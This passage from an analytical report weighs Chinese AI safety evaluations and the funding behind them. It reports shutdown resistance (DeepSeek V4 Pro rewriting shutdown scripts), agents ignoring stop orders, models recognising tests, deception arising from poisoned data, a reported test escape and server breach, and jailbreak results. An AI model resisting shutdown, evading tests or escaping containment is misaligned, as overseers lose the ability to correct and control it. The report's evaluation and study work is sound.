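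### What an experiment can do that a signature cannot

Yang Yaodong has provided both kinds of evidence, by signing a statement in Beijing and by testing the theory that heavily aligned models revert faster than lightly aligned ones. The signature depended on Yang's beliefs and on whatever else leads people to sign statements, but the training runs could have shown the theory to be wrong whatever Yang believed, and a sceptic with a few suitable models can repeat them.

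Fudan's team took its definition of danger and most of its method from American companies but got a different answer from theirs. It also reported that Alibaba's model, Qwen, crossed the red line more often than Meta's, which suggests that the team's main aim was not to flatter Chinese industry.

The experiments could still share a mistake, because the Fudan papers and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* all put a language model into an artificial situation with tools that let it copy itself. If such situations exaggerate what agents do in ordinary use, they would distort results in any country. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Fudan's second study used the same protocol as its first, so any flaw in the protocol would affect both.

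Suppose there is a 20% chance that an experimental set-up is flawed in a way that always gives a positive result. If the set-up is sound, it gives a positive result 90% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Starting from even odds, one positive result raises the probability of the claim to 77%. A second positive result from the same set-up raises it to only 80%, because both results may come from the same flaw. If the second positive result instead comes from a different set-up, with an independent 20% chance of such a flaw, the probability rises to 92%.

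Testing more models with the same software therefore adds less evidence than it appears to, even when the models come from different countries. Shanghai AI Lab's switch to testing for unprompted replication was more informative than running another dozen models through Fudan's test would have been. Logs from agents working in real companies would be better still, because nobody would have designed the situation to make copying look attractive.

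## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities in AI models

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are meant to measure how much harm a model could do, or help someone do, and whether its safeguards would prevent this. Since 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI, CAICT and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) have all published such evaluations. Some of their results seem to contradict one another, or the results of American government tests of Chinese models. Differences in what the evaluators measured explain most of these contradictions at least partly.

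### From red lines to zones

A score on a hacking test means little until somebody decides what score is too high. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a method for deciding this, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its six stages, which Tse and colleagues later adapted for open-weight models, range from identifying risks to making particular people responsible for managing them.

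Shanghai AI Lab explains the thresholds in its July 2025 technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. A red line is an outcome nobody should accept. The developer finds the yellow lines by working out how a deployment environment, a threat source and an enabling capability could combine to produce that outcome.

A yellow line is a concrete scenario that specifies an unacceptable outcome, a threat source, an enabling capability and a deployment environment. For example, the outcome could be a blackout across a large city, the threat source a criminal gang or the model itself, the capability skill at breaking into computer networks, and the environment an unmonitored agent with internet access. A model that makes the scenario realistic has crossed the yellow line, even if no attack has taken place.

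The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones, as in the open-weight guidance, but a red rating can halt a model's development as well as its release.

This method accounts for the fact that a skill is less dangerous in a model that only a few trusted organisations can use. But of the three ingredients, evaluators can directly test only capability. They have to estimate who might attack and in what circumstances, so two careful teams with the same test scores could put a model in different zones.

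### Shanghai AI Lab's two reports

Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models for the July 2025 report, partly with software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and none crossed a red line. Eight of the models were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
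| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone, because the risk does not depend on capability alone |

The green result for AI research is less reassuring than it looks, because a model could pass the experiment and still be very good at speeding up AI research, the trend that worried TC260 in version 3.0 of its framework. Shanghai AI Lab describes the experiment as a test for models that appear to share their developers' goals while secretly pursuing different ones.

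Shanghai AI Lab was uncertain about the biological and chemical risks of the models. Its tests measured hazardous knowledge, refusals and the ability to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, but it thought it would need detailed threat modelling to say more. It also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newer models.

Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the report in February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested 13 models, including eight from six Chinese companies, but none from DeepSeek. They revised five risk areas but did not change biology and chemistry, or collusion. Their introduction describes what changed in each area but does not sort the models into zones, so the results are hard to compare with those from 2025.

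Much of the new work was on hacking. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built a test called PACEbench because they thought existing tests were too easy or artificial. Concordia AI reports that in the original study, seven frontier models could exploit some individual vulnerabilities but did much worse when attacking networks of several machines. None got past real defences such as a web application firewall.

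Liu and colleagues expanded PACEbench to 32 environments. They also summarise results on hacking puzzles, in which models solved the easier ones quickly but failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. The models usually succeeded on the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from errors. These limits were probably short-lived, because less than six months after the tests ended on 31 January 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

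The results on deception were more worrying. Training a model on data with only 1–5% bad examples made it dishonest about other subjects. Agents that accumulated memories and built their own tools also developed unsafe behaviors, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection.

Training models to resist persuasion worked better, reducing shifts in the models' opinions by up to 62%, but it does not protect people from persuasive models.

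Liu and colleagues also studied agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that taking part did not seem to make them less safe. Reassuring results are scarce in Chinese research on self-replication, so it is a good sign that they published this one.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Shanghai AI Lab's reports each assess models at a single point in time. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks the models of 15 leading developers over time in four areas: cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index. The most worrying models are those that combine high capability with weak safeguards.

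*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, from late 2025. The report found that the highest risk index had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. It also found that reasoning models were far more capable than others but about equally safe.

OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. The indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell in the three misuse areas. Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply in biology. The Grok models, from the American company xAI, had the worst trend in loss of control.

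Concordia's figures also show how much a result can depend on the choice of test. In one test of harmful biology questions, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the time, compared with only 15% in another.

Loss of control is harder to measure than refusals. One of the platform's measures is an honesty test, on which only four models scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, since a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but a model can lie to please a user and still shut down when told to. The 50% increase is therefore in the warning signs Concordia chose to measure, and nobody knows how closely those correspond to the risk of losing control.

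In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while those against loss of control were stagnating, which fits what Chinese companies had been doing. A developer can write thousands of dangerous questions and train a model to refuse them, but there is no equally simple way to train it to accept correction in situations nobody has thought of.

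In August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The largest increase in the first report had been 50% over a year. Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so a change in its tests or scoring could explain part of the jump. Models also became much better at hacking in 2026, which could explain another part. A model whose index has tripled is not necessarily three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, because the index is not a probability.

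### A test that DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek did not sign the Chinese companies' safety pledge when CnAISDA reissued it in 2025, but a year later it commissioned Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

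The main finding was that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area tested, and that it was substantially safer than the previous version. It could help someone find and exploit security flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on some biology tests.

Its resistance to attack was much worse. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, which are extra protections around a model, improved its robustness by 18 to 47 points. DeepSeek can apply them on its own service, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

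On loss of control, Concordia found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy or improve itself. However, it avoided being shut down by rewriting shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. TC260 had described the same behaviour two months earlier, based on industry reports that did not name the models. Concordia's result is better evidence because it identifies the model and gives a rate.

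The 40% rate is hard to interpret because the model may have known it was being tested. Concordia often found signs of this in the logs from the shutdown test and from another well-known test of misbehaving agents. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would (making the rate too low), or it might treat the shutdown script as an obstacle in a puzzle and remove it more readily than it would in a real office (making the rate too high). Concordia advises caution with these results.

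### Coding models and a 94-part benchmark

CAICT's findings are more critical of Chinese developers. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated two of them high-risk. CAICT published the results in November 2025, and Concordia AI reports them in detail. Non-experts got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of more advanced attempts to trick them, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

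CAICT first published its ratings in July 2025, the same month that Shanghai AI Lab put every model it tested, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, in the green zone for cyber offence. The two institutions tested different sets of models and measured different things. CAICT tested what a model would do for someone with bad intentions and little skill, while Shanghai AI Lab tested how well models could solve hacking problems and carry out attacks themselves. A model that is mediocre at hacking but rarely refuses a request could do badly in CAICT's tests and still fall in Shanghai AI Lab's green zone.

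CAICT's numbers are useful for anyone worried about cybercrime, but its report does not cover biological, chemical or nuclear risks. A newer official project may be even further from addressing catastrophic risk. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities have begun building their own benchmark, and the concerns Chen mentions are data leaks and hallucinations.

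Beijing-AISI instead tried to cover nearly all of AI safety. Its *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into 94 dimensions, from insults and privacy to self-replication and threats to human existence. The researchers tested 22 models, with and without five kinds of jailbreak, and published the benchmark for others to use. Zeng Yi, who leads Beijing-AISI, is one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

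Most models did well on tests of harmful content and of safety in particular industries, but much worse on tests of their safety as agents, in scientific work, in social situations and on catastrophic risks. Some agents kept pursuing a goal after a human told them to stop. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have had years to train models on the older risks, and that models have partly learned to avoid forbidden words without understanding what is harmful.

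Claude models ranked first for overall safety, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models alongside or close behind. Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama models were less consistent. Llama looked safe until the testers used jailbreaks, which raised the attack success rate to at least several times its original level. A version of DeepSeek's V3.2 that the company had optimised for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version. Concordia similarly found that reasoning models had become more capable but not safer.

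A ranking this broad is hard to use for any one purpose. A model can rank well by being polite and careful with personal data, even if it does badly on self-replication. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe should use the results for dimensions such as self-replication instead of the overall ranking.

### American and British tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai released it. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

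CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was well below even Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Public tests can leak into training data, effectively showing a model the answers. CAISI's figures are consistent with this, as GLM-5.2 was 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on a public software test and 19 points behind on the private one. Scores also depend on the instructions a model is given. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without them.

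In CAISI's tests of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI wrote for help with hacking that had an obviously malicious purpose. It refused none of ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks on software but lacked the malicious framing. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of the time could still complete all ten by chance, but the contrast with the first test is too large to be an accident. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what it would help someone do. Tong and colleagues describe the same weakness in current models.

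In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones. This may not conflict with ForesightSafety Bench, in which DeepSeek's models were about as safe as OpenAI's, because the two evaluations tested different generations of models and sensitive biology is only a small part of the 94-part benchmark.

The test conditions also differed. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but tested the American models' safeguards with the developers' extra filters switched on. It acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results. In Concordia's test of DeepSeek, guardrails made a difference of up to 47 points, which suggests the effect could be large.

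CAISI's comparison is therefore unfair to Chinese companies as a measure of the services they sell, but fair as a measure of what a criminal could get, because a criminal can download the Chinese models and run them without filters but cannot do the same with Opus. It probably makes the Chinese models look safer than they are, since people can also remove the refusals built into an open-weight model, and CAISI did not test models altered in this way.

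The American and Chinese evaluators agree reasonably well on capability. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro could solve 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 39% for GLM-5.2 and about 70% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Concordia ran its own mix of tests on a later version of V4 Pro and also found it behind the best open-weight and closed models. British and American testers jointly examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, rated it well below the frontier at hacking, and found its safeguards weak.

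The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes similar trends across the industry. AISI reports that models began to complete expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, and that they outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. In Concordia's monitor, four models outperformed human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols.

### How much weight the results deserve

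A Chinese institution that publishes unfavorable findings about Chinese models risks embarrassing a national champion and giving foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere, so it is less likely to publish findings it does not believe. This makes its findings more credible than the same findings from a foreign rival, though how much more depends on the institution.

CAICT has probably acted most against its own interests. It published high-risk ratings for models from the country's best-known developers, even though its ministry wants the AI industry to grow. But it also runs an assessment scheme for companies, which looks more necessary if their models are unsafe.

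National interest is a poor guide to Concordia AI's motives. Evidence of danger tends to help the organisation, because its mission is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and it offers consulting on AI safety. However, its report on DeepSeek is more credible because it criticised a paying client. DeepSeek also deserves some credit for agreeing to terms that prevented it from suppressing the 40% figure.

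Zeng Yi has warned about human extinction for years, so it is unsurprising that his team at Beijing-AISI found weaknesses related to existential risk. But neither alarm about AI nor patriotism would explain why a Beijing institute ranked an American company's models first. Shanghai AI Lab's finding that no model had crossed a red line deserves more caution, because the laboratory has government backing and Chinese industry would have wanted this result.

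The same reasoning applies to CAISI. It is an American government agency, and its finding that American models are more capable and better protected suits its government. Its results in favour of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are more surprising. The model withstood all 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI used to try to hijack it as an agent, and it resisted new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did.

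The evaluators' willingness to publish bad news makes it more likely that they reported their scores honestly, but their tests could still measure the wrong thing. Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia and CAISI have all used CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles from Stanford, which shows that Chinese evaluators have adopted the field's tools. If all three find that models are getting better at CyBench, the models probably are better at those puzzles, but the agreement would not reveal a flaw in the puzzles themselves.

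Chinese researchers have made similar criticisms. Tong and colleagues say the field relies too much on data derived from existing benchmarks, and other researchers built PACEbench because they did not trust the existing tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature, in China and elsewhere.

Hacking tests have more real-world evidence behind them than other tests of dangerous capabilities. Z.ai's models did well on them and then found more than two thousand flaws in real software. In biology, the evaluators agree that models have expert knowledge, but a high score does not show that a novice could use this knowledge to make a weapon. Showing this would require careful trials with human participants, and even those would have to stop well short of making a weapon.

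Tests for loss of control have the least support. Concordia's honesty scores and shutdown results are among the most direct measurements available, but no one has yet been able to compare such scores with how models behave when they believe nobody is testing them. A bad score is at least a reason to look further, but a good score is harder to trust because a model able to hide its intentions from people might also recognise the test and pass it.

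## Grant records, careers and shared methods

The argument from China depends on the assumption that Chinese scientists, companies and officials are largely independent of the Western donors who built the field. This seems true of their salaries. It is less true of the meetings they attend, and much less true of the ideas they work with. A project can depend on the Western philanthropic network in one way but not in others. For example, Fudan's researchers work for a Chinese university but took their definition of self-replication from American companies.

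### Who pays for IDAIS

The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, runs IDAIS. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI developed the first meeting with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who then co-founded the Forum. The Forum began in 2023 as a project under FAR.AI's financial sponsorship and later became independent. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) adds that FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined its board. The Forum describes its mission as driving "global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks", so its staff start from the view that the risks are real.

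Three funders list grants for this work on their websites. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, lists two that Open Philanthropy recommended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn and a few other donors on grants, lists one for the Forum and one for IDAIS. The Packard Foundation lists two more on its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page.

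| Donor | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Two grants for AI policy work | $1,167,513 | 43% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $580,000 for the Forum and $500,000 for IDAIS, both in 2024 funding rounds | $1,080,000 | 40% |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, both for IDAIS | $450,000 | 17% |

The two donors at the centre of the network therefore account for 83% of these grants. The true share could differ, because other donors may have given money without announcing it and the Chinese hosts may have paid some of the costs in Beijing and Shanghai. Support from Packard, a large general foundation outside the network, suggests that IDAIS can now attract other money, but Packard's first grant came in 2025, after three of the meetings.

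Tallinn's $500,000 for IDAIS came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee, which does not take applications. According to the fund's *Initiative Committee* page, the committee makes grants "on its own initiative" and approaches people who could advance its priorities, which Tallinn helped to write. A leading donor therefore actively wanted to support IDAIS.

The Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, has also received about $3.8 million from Tallinn through the fund since that year, not counting matching pledges or gifts to the center's separate action fund. Nearly all of the $3.8 million came in funding rounds after the first half of 2023, so it can't have contributed much to the statement.

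None of these grant lists shows a payment to a Chinese scientist. The Beijing meeting was held at a luxury hotel, the Aman Summer Palace, but a few nights there is very unlikely to have persuaded Andrew Yao that AI might wipe out humanity. The money matters more because it determines which meetings happen and who sends the invitations. When donors fund a series of meetings that each end in a statement, the number of statements is evidence of the donors' commitment. Chinese opinion can be judged from who attended and what they said afterwards in China.

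The network's money could even have discouraged some Chinese scientists from attending. In 2024 the committee that supported IDAIS gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls. A Chinese scientist who knew about this grant would have had a reason to avoid events with the same donor, so attendance is slightly better evidence of sincere concern.

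### Concordia AI's money and reach

Concordia AI calls itself an independent social enterprise, and its funding is harder to trace. In the acknowledgements of their guidance on open-weight models, Tse and colleagues thank reviewers and workshop participants but do not name a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants, which goes back to 2019, includes none to Concordia or to any university or laboratory in mainland China. This makes direct support from Tallinn through the fund unlikely, but does not rule out money from Open Philanthropy or from intermediaries such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which Tallinn has supported.

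DeepSeek paid Concordia for at least one report, and other clients may pay for its advice. None of these records shows who pays for the rest of its work, which anyone would need to know before counting Concordia as a Chinese voice outside the network.

The question matters because Concordia has had a part in so much of the Chinese evidence:

| Concordia's part | Work | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote or ran | Risk framework with Shanghai AI Lab, biological and chemical tests for the lab's first risk report, open-weight guidance with Z.ai, risk monitor, DeepSeek assessment | 5 |
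| Helped to steer | 2026 Singapore Consensus | 1 |
| Counted | Chinese safety papers and research groups | 1 |
| Convened | Safety forums at the World AI Conference in 2025 and 2026, workshops on open-weight models in Paris and Shanghai | 4 |

Shanghai AI Lab published the July 2025 report under its own name, but Liu and colleagues thank Concordia in the acknowledgements for conducting the biological and chemical tests. Concordia's own monitor also covers biology. A reader might take the two publications as the views of two Chinese institutions on biological risk, even though Concordia did the testing for both.

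Concordia contributed to at least three of the six main Chinese evaluations: its monitor, its DeepSeek assessment and the lab's first report. It also co-wrote the framework behind the lab's second report, for which Liu and colleagues thank it again. Only CAICT's tests of coding models and Beijing-AISI's benchmark show no sign of its involvement.

Concordia AI decides what its database counts as frontier AI safety, and its 2024 categories drew on the work of Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Those categories included research on watermarks and deepfake detection under "systemic safety". The researchers may have been thinking about fraud or copyright, and may never have heard of frontier AI safety as a field. Their work is still their own, and a Peking University experiment does not become less independent because Concordia lists it.

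The number of research groups also depends on the definition. In an autumn 2025 interview, Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, put it at around 31, while the 2026 report lists 28. Concordia published its dataset and method in 2024, so a sceptic can recount the papers under a narrower definition.

Concordia also brings this evidence to foreign decision-makers. Tse gave the 2023 edition of its report to other participants at the Bletchley summit, and Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. Tse later wrote an article for *Time* whose title, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", comes close to summarising the argument from China. A Western expert who says that China cares about these risks may therefore be relying on information from an organisation that wants the West to believe it.

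The information may still be accurate. Concordia has reported facts that do not suit its case, such as CAICT's medium-to-low ranking of loss of control and the near absence of AI from official accounts of the World Internet Conference. An organisation that only wanted to exaggerate Chinese concern would probably have left them out.

### State, university and company money

Most of the Chinese research seems to have Chinese funding. AI Frontiers describes Shanghai AI Lab as state-backed, and the lab's two risk reports acknowledge its own staff and Concordia but no foreign donor. BAAI and CAICT also depend on the state, and most of the research groups in Concordia's latest count are at universities, which in China are mostly public.

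The paper on Beijing-AISI's benchmark, by Tong and colleagues, has 21 authors, all with only Chinese affiliations. Most of these are public bodies, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its university. Seven authors, including Zeng Yi, also belong to a Chinese organisation called Long-term AI, whose funding is less obvious. Affiliations don't show who funded a particular project, so a foreign grant could in principle have supported some of this work. But there is no sign of one on Tallinn's list, and most of these institutions do not need foreign grants.

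The network funds work on understanding China, but it gives the money to organisations outside the country. The Oxford China Policy Lab, for example, received about $1.4 million, mostly from Moskovitz, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, not counting matching pledges.

On funding, the premise holds for the experiments, most of the evaluations and the government documents. It does not hold for IDAIS, and it is unproven for Concordia.

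Chinese state funding also creates dependence, though. If Chinese ministries begin to fund AI safety generously, researchers will move into it for the jobs, and the number of Chinese papers will become as poor a guide to whether the ideas are right as the growth of the Western field is. For now, researchers seem to be under pressure to work on capabilities instead.

### A few people in the middle

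The heads of the Safe AI Forum and Concordia AI have both been affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre founded at Oxford. Fynn Heide was there before he co-founded the Forum, and Tse has been a policy affiliate for years. GovAI belongs to the network, and Tallinn has given it about $1.6 million through the fund since 2021, excluding matching pledges.

Tse described his career in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He was a student at Tsinghua when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, made him curious about how people should govern AI. He pursued that interest at GovAI in Britain. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on the release of GPT-2, an early language model. He then returned to Beijing, worked with BAAI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia.

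Tse now holds positions in both Western and Chinese organisations. GovAI's *Brian Tse* page still lists him as an affiliate. It also lists him as an adviser to the World AI Conference and an expert member of the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, the body behind the Chinese companies' pledge. There is no evidence that Tse drafted the pledge, but its overlap with the Seoul text is less surprising given that a committee member knows the Western discussion so well.

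His colleague Kwan Yee Ng has a similar background. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng* page, she was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where much of the early thinking on AI risk took place, and then worked with a professor of international relations at Peking University. She manages Concordia's work with the United Nations and the AI summits, and has helped write the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio leads. Tallinn gave the Oxford Martin initiative, where she is an affiliate, $311,000 in 2025.

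The podcast's host asked Tse whether Concordia was the FAR.AI of China. Tse saw "a lot of common ground in terms of our mission" but said Concordia was also heavily involved in national policy and standards. The two organisations have since co-hosted a workshop at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, one of those that fed into the open-weight guidance.

The scientists who sign the statements mostly have different backgrounds. Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying made their names in other fields and did not need the network for their careers. They have plenty of foreign contacts, but many of these are unconnected to AI safety donors. Xue, for example, is dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman Scholars programme, where about 80% of the students come from abroad, according to Singer and colleagues. Such contact exposes people to Western ideas without giving them a reason to agree.

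The network has influence in China mainly through a few intermediaries who organise meetings, write frameworks and choose topics. They could not make Fu Ying sign something she thought was foolish, but they can make sure she sees the right text. Not all of them became concerned about AI safety in Oxford, since Tse says he was asking the questions before he got there.

Chinese endorsers may also not form their views independently. Tse describes China's technology and policy circles as "quite intertwined" and thinks this may make policy views more coherent across Chinese cities than between Silicon Valley and Washington. If so, endorsements of the same claim by a professor, a company and a ministry in the same year might be closer to one independent opinion than three.

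### Software, tests and definitions

Chinese safety research is least independent of foreign work in its ideas and methods. Shanghai AI Lab tested models for its 2025 report using Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Inspect gives a model a set of tasks, records its answers and actions, and scores them. A fault in the software could affect results in both London and Shanghai, but this is the least worrying kind of dependence because anyone can read the code. Shared software also makes results easier to compare, because a difference between two laboratories' results is then more likely to come from the models or the tasks.

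Borrowed tasks and definitions matter more. AI Frontiers says that before Shanghai AI Lab's report, Chinese work had paid limited attention to risks such as strategic deception and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. It cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who saw the report as a sign that Chinese evaluations were converging with British and American ones in the risks they study and the methods they use. If Western researchers missed an important danger, or spent years on one that does not exist, Shanghai AI Lab has probably copied the mistake.

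Some of the shared methods, however, come from outside AI research. In their open-weight guidance, Tse and colleagues rely on the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report, but also on IEC/ISO 31010, a general international standard for assessing risk. Two teams that follow the same engineering standard will produce similar documents even if neither has read the other's work. Similar stages and headings are therefore weak evidence of copying, unlike the identical phrases in the Seoul and Chinese pledges.

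### Did the concern spread to China or start there?

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as a case of "international-borne ideas about AI safety" spreading into a different political system. The timing supports their view, since the institute, the company pledge and the evaluations all came after Western versions. CnAISDA's founding document also describes the work of safety institutes as evaluation, research and standard setting, which largely matches the three functions Britain gave its own institute in 2023.

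An AI Frontiers article reaches the same conclusion and uses the term "organic diffusion", but it isn't independent support, because the same three authors wrote it and based it on the Carnegie paper. One of them, Oliver Guest, works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has received $465,000 from Tallinn and the same amount from Moskovitz through the fund since 2024, excluding matching pledges. The research on whether Chinese concern is independent of the network therefore comes partly from within the network. The connection is not very troubling here, because the field's supporters would presumably have preferred the conclusion that China had discovered the risks by itself.

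The rival reading is that the concern began in China and later found foreign company. Singer and colleagues supply most of the material for this too. They trace worries about catastrophic risk to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and describe ideas "organically developing" in China that then joined an international movement. The difficulty is finding out who these scientists were and what they had read. The paper's main text does not name them, and the other early evidence is weaker than it looks:

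- **The Politburo in 2018.** Concordia's *AI Safety in China #20* describes the April 2025 study session as the first on AI development and safety since 2018. This shows early interest at the top, but at that time the leadership's language about anquan usually referred to national security.
- **Fu Ying's principles of 2019.** Fu led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe, or secure, and controllable. The same caution applies to this wording.
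- **BAAI's ethics principles.** BAAI is a Chinese institution with Chinese money, but Tse worked on the principles after his time at GovAI.
- **The ethical norms of 2021.** These do call for human control, though probably with ordinary products in mind.

Western work on losing control of AI also predates the late 2010s. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the subject, in 2014, so a Chinese scientist who was worried in 2018 could have read it or learned of its ideas secondhand. Showing that the concern arose separately would take something like a Chinese paper that argues for it without citing Western authors, preferably on different grounds.

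Chinese concern about AI safety predates IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum and the first safety institutes by several years, so the grants for those meetings cannot have created it. At most, the grants gave people who were already worried a larger audience and a common vocabulary.

People in both countries may also have reacted to the same events without copying each other. AlphaGo impressed a student in Beijing as much as researchers in London. Tse also mentions a survey, taken after ChatGPT came out, in which members of the Chinese public thought very advanced AI could pose an existential risk, but a largely controllable one. Few respondents could have had any connection to the donors, although some had presumably seen the same films and news reports as people elsewhere.

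Since 2023 ideas have moved in both directions, which makes their origins even harder to separate. Zeng Yi sat on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, and Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser. Concordia AI reports that Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 about "red lines" that AI must not cross. The Oxford statement had used the term three months earlier, and participants at the Beijing meeting defined it two months later. Li may have taken the term from IDAIS, but Chinese officials had long used "red line" (红线) for limits on everything from farmland to pollution.

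The two readings can both be right if they apply to different things. The worry that AI could escape human control probably arose partly within China, while the institutes, safety frameworks and tests for dealing with it mostly came from abroad. If so, Chinese engagement would give some independent support to the claim that the risks are real, but very little to the choice of methods until Chinese researchers test those methods themselves.

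### How independent is each kind of evidence?

The ratings below are rough judgements of independence from the Western field and its donors, not from the Chinese state. "Low" means the network or its close partners supplied most of the money, people or ideas, or other Western sources supplied most of the ideas. "High" means little or no sign of this. The ideas column rates where the ideas came from. A low or medium rating there counts less against an experiment than against a statement, because an experiment can still test a borrowed idea fairly.

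| Evidence | Money | People | Ideas | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statements | Low | Medium | Low | Open Philanthropy and Tallinn gave most of the known grants. A Western nonprofit runs the meetings, but two of the four founding conveners were Chinese and the signatories have their own careers. |
| Chinese companies' pledge | High | Medium | Low | The companies pay their own way. Tse sits on the alliance's safety committee, and some of the wording matches the Seoul text. |
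| Open-weight guidance | Medium | Low | Medium | Z.ai supplied three of the eight contributors and Concordia, whose funders are unclear, supplied the rest. The guidance adapts international methods to a problem that Chinese developers know well. |
| CnAISDA | High | Medium | Low | State-supervised bodies make up the network. Several of its leading figures also signed IDAIS statements, and its founding document follows the British model. |
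| Government documents | High | Medium | Medium | Officials issue them, but IDAIS signatories advise the government and Concordia takes part in setting standards. Calls for human control are older than IDAIS, while the recent examples of misbehaving models resemble Western reports. |
| University experiments | High | High | Medium | Chinese universities employ most of the researchers, and few have visible ties to the network. Most of the questions are Western, but the experiments and some of the theory are new. |
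| CAICT and Beijing-AISI evaluations | High | Medium | Medium | Chinese institutions did the work. Zeng Yi and two people from CAICT signed IDAIS statements. Both bodies wrote tests of their own, though some of the risk categories are Western. |
| Shanghai AI Lab evaluations | High | Medium | Low | The state backs the lab and its own staff did most of the work, but Concordia ran some of the tests. The lab used British software and Western risk categories. |
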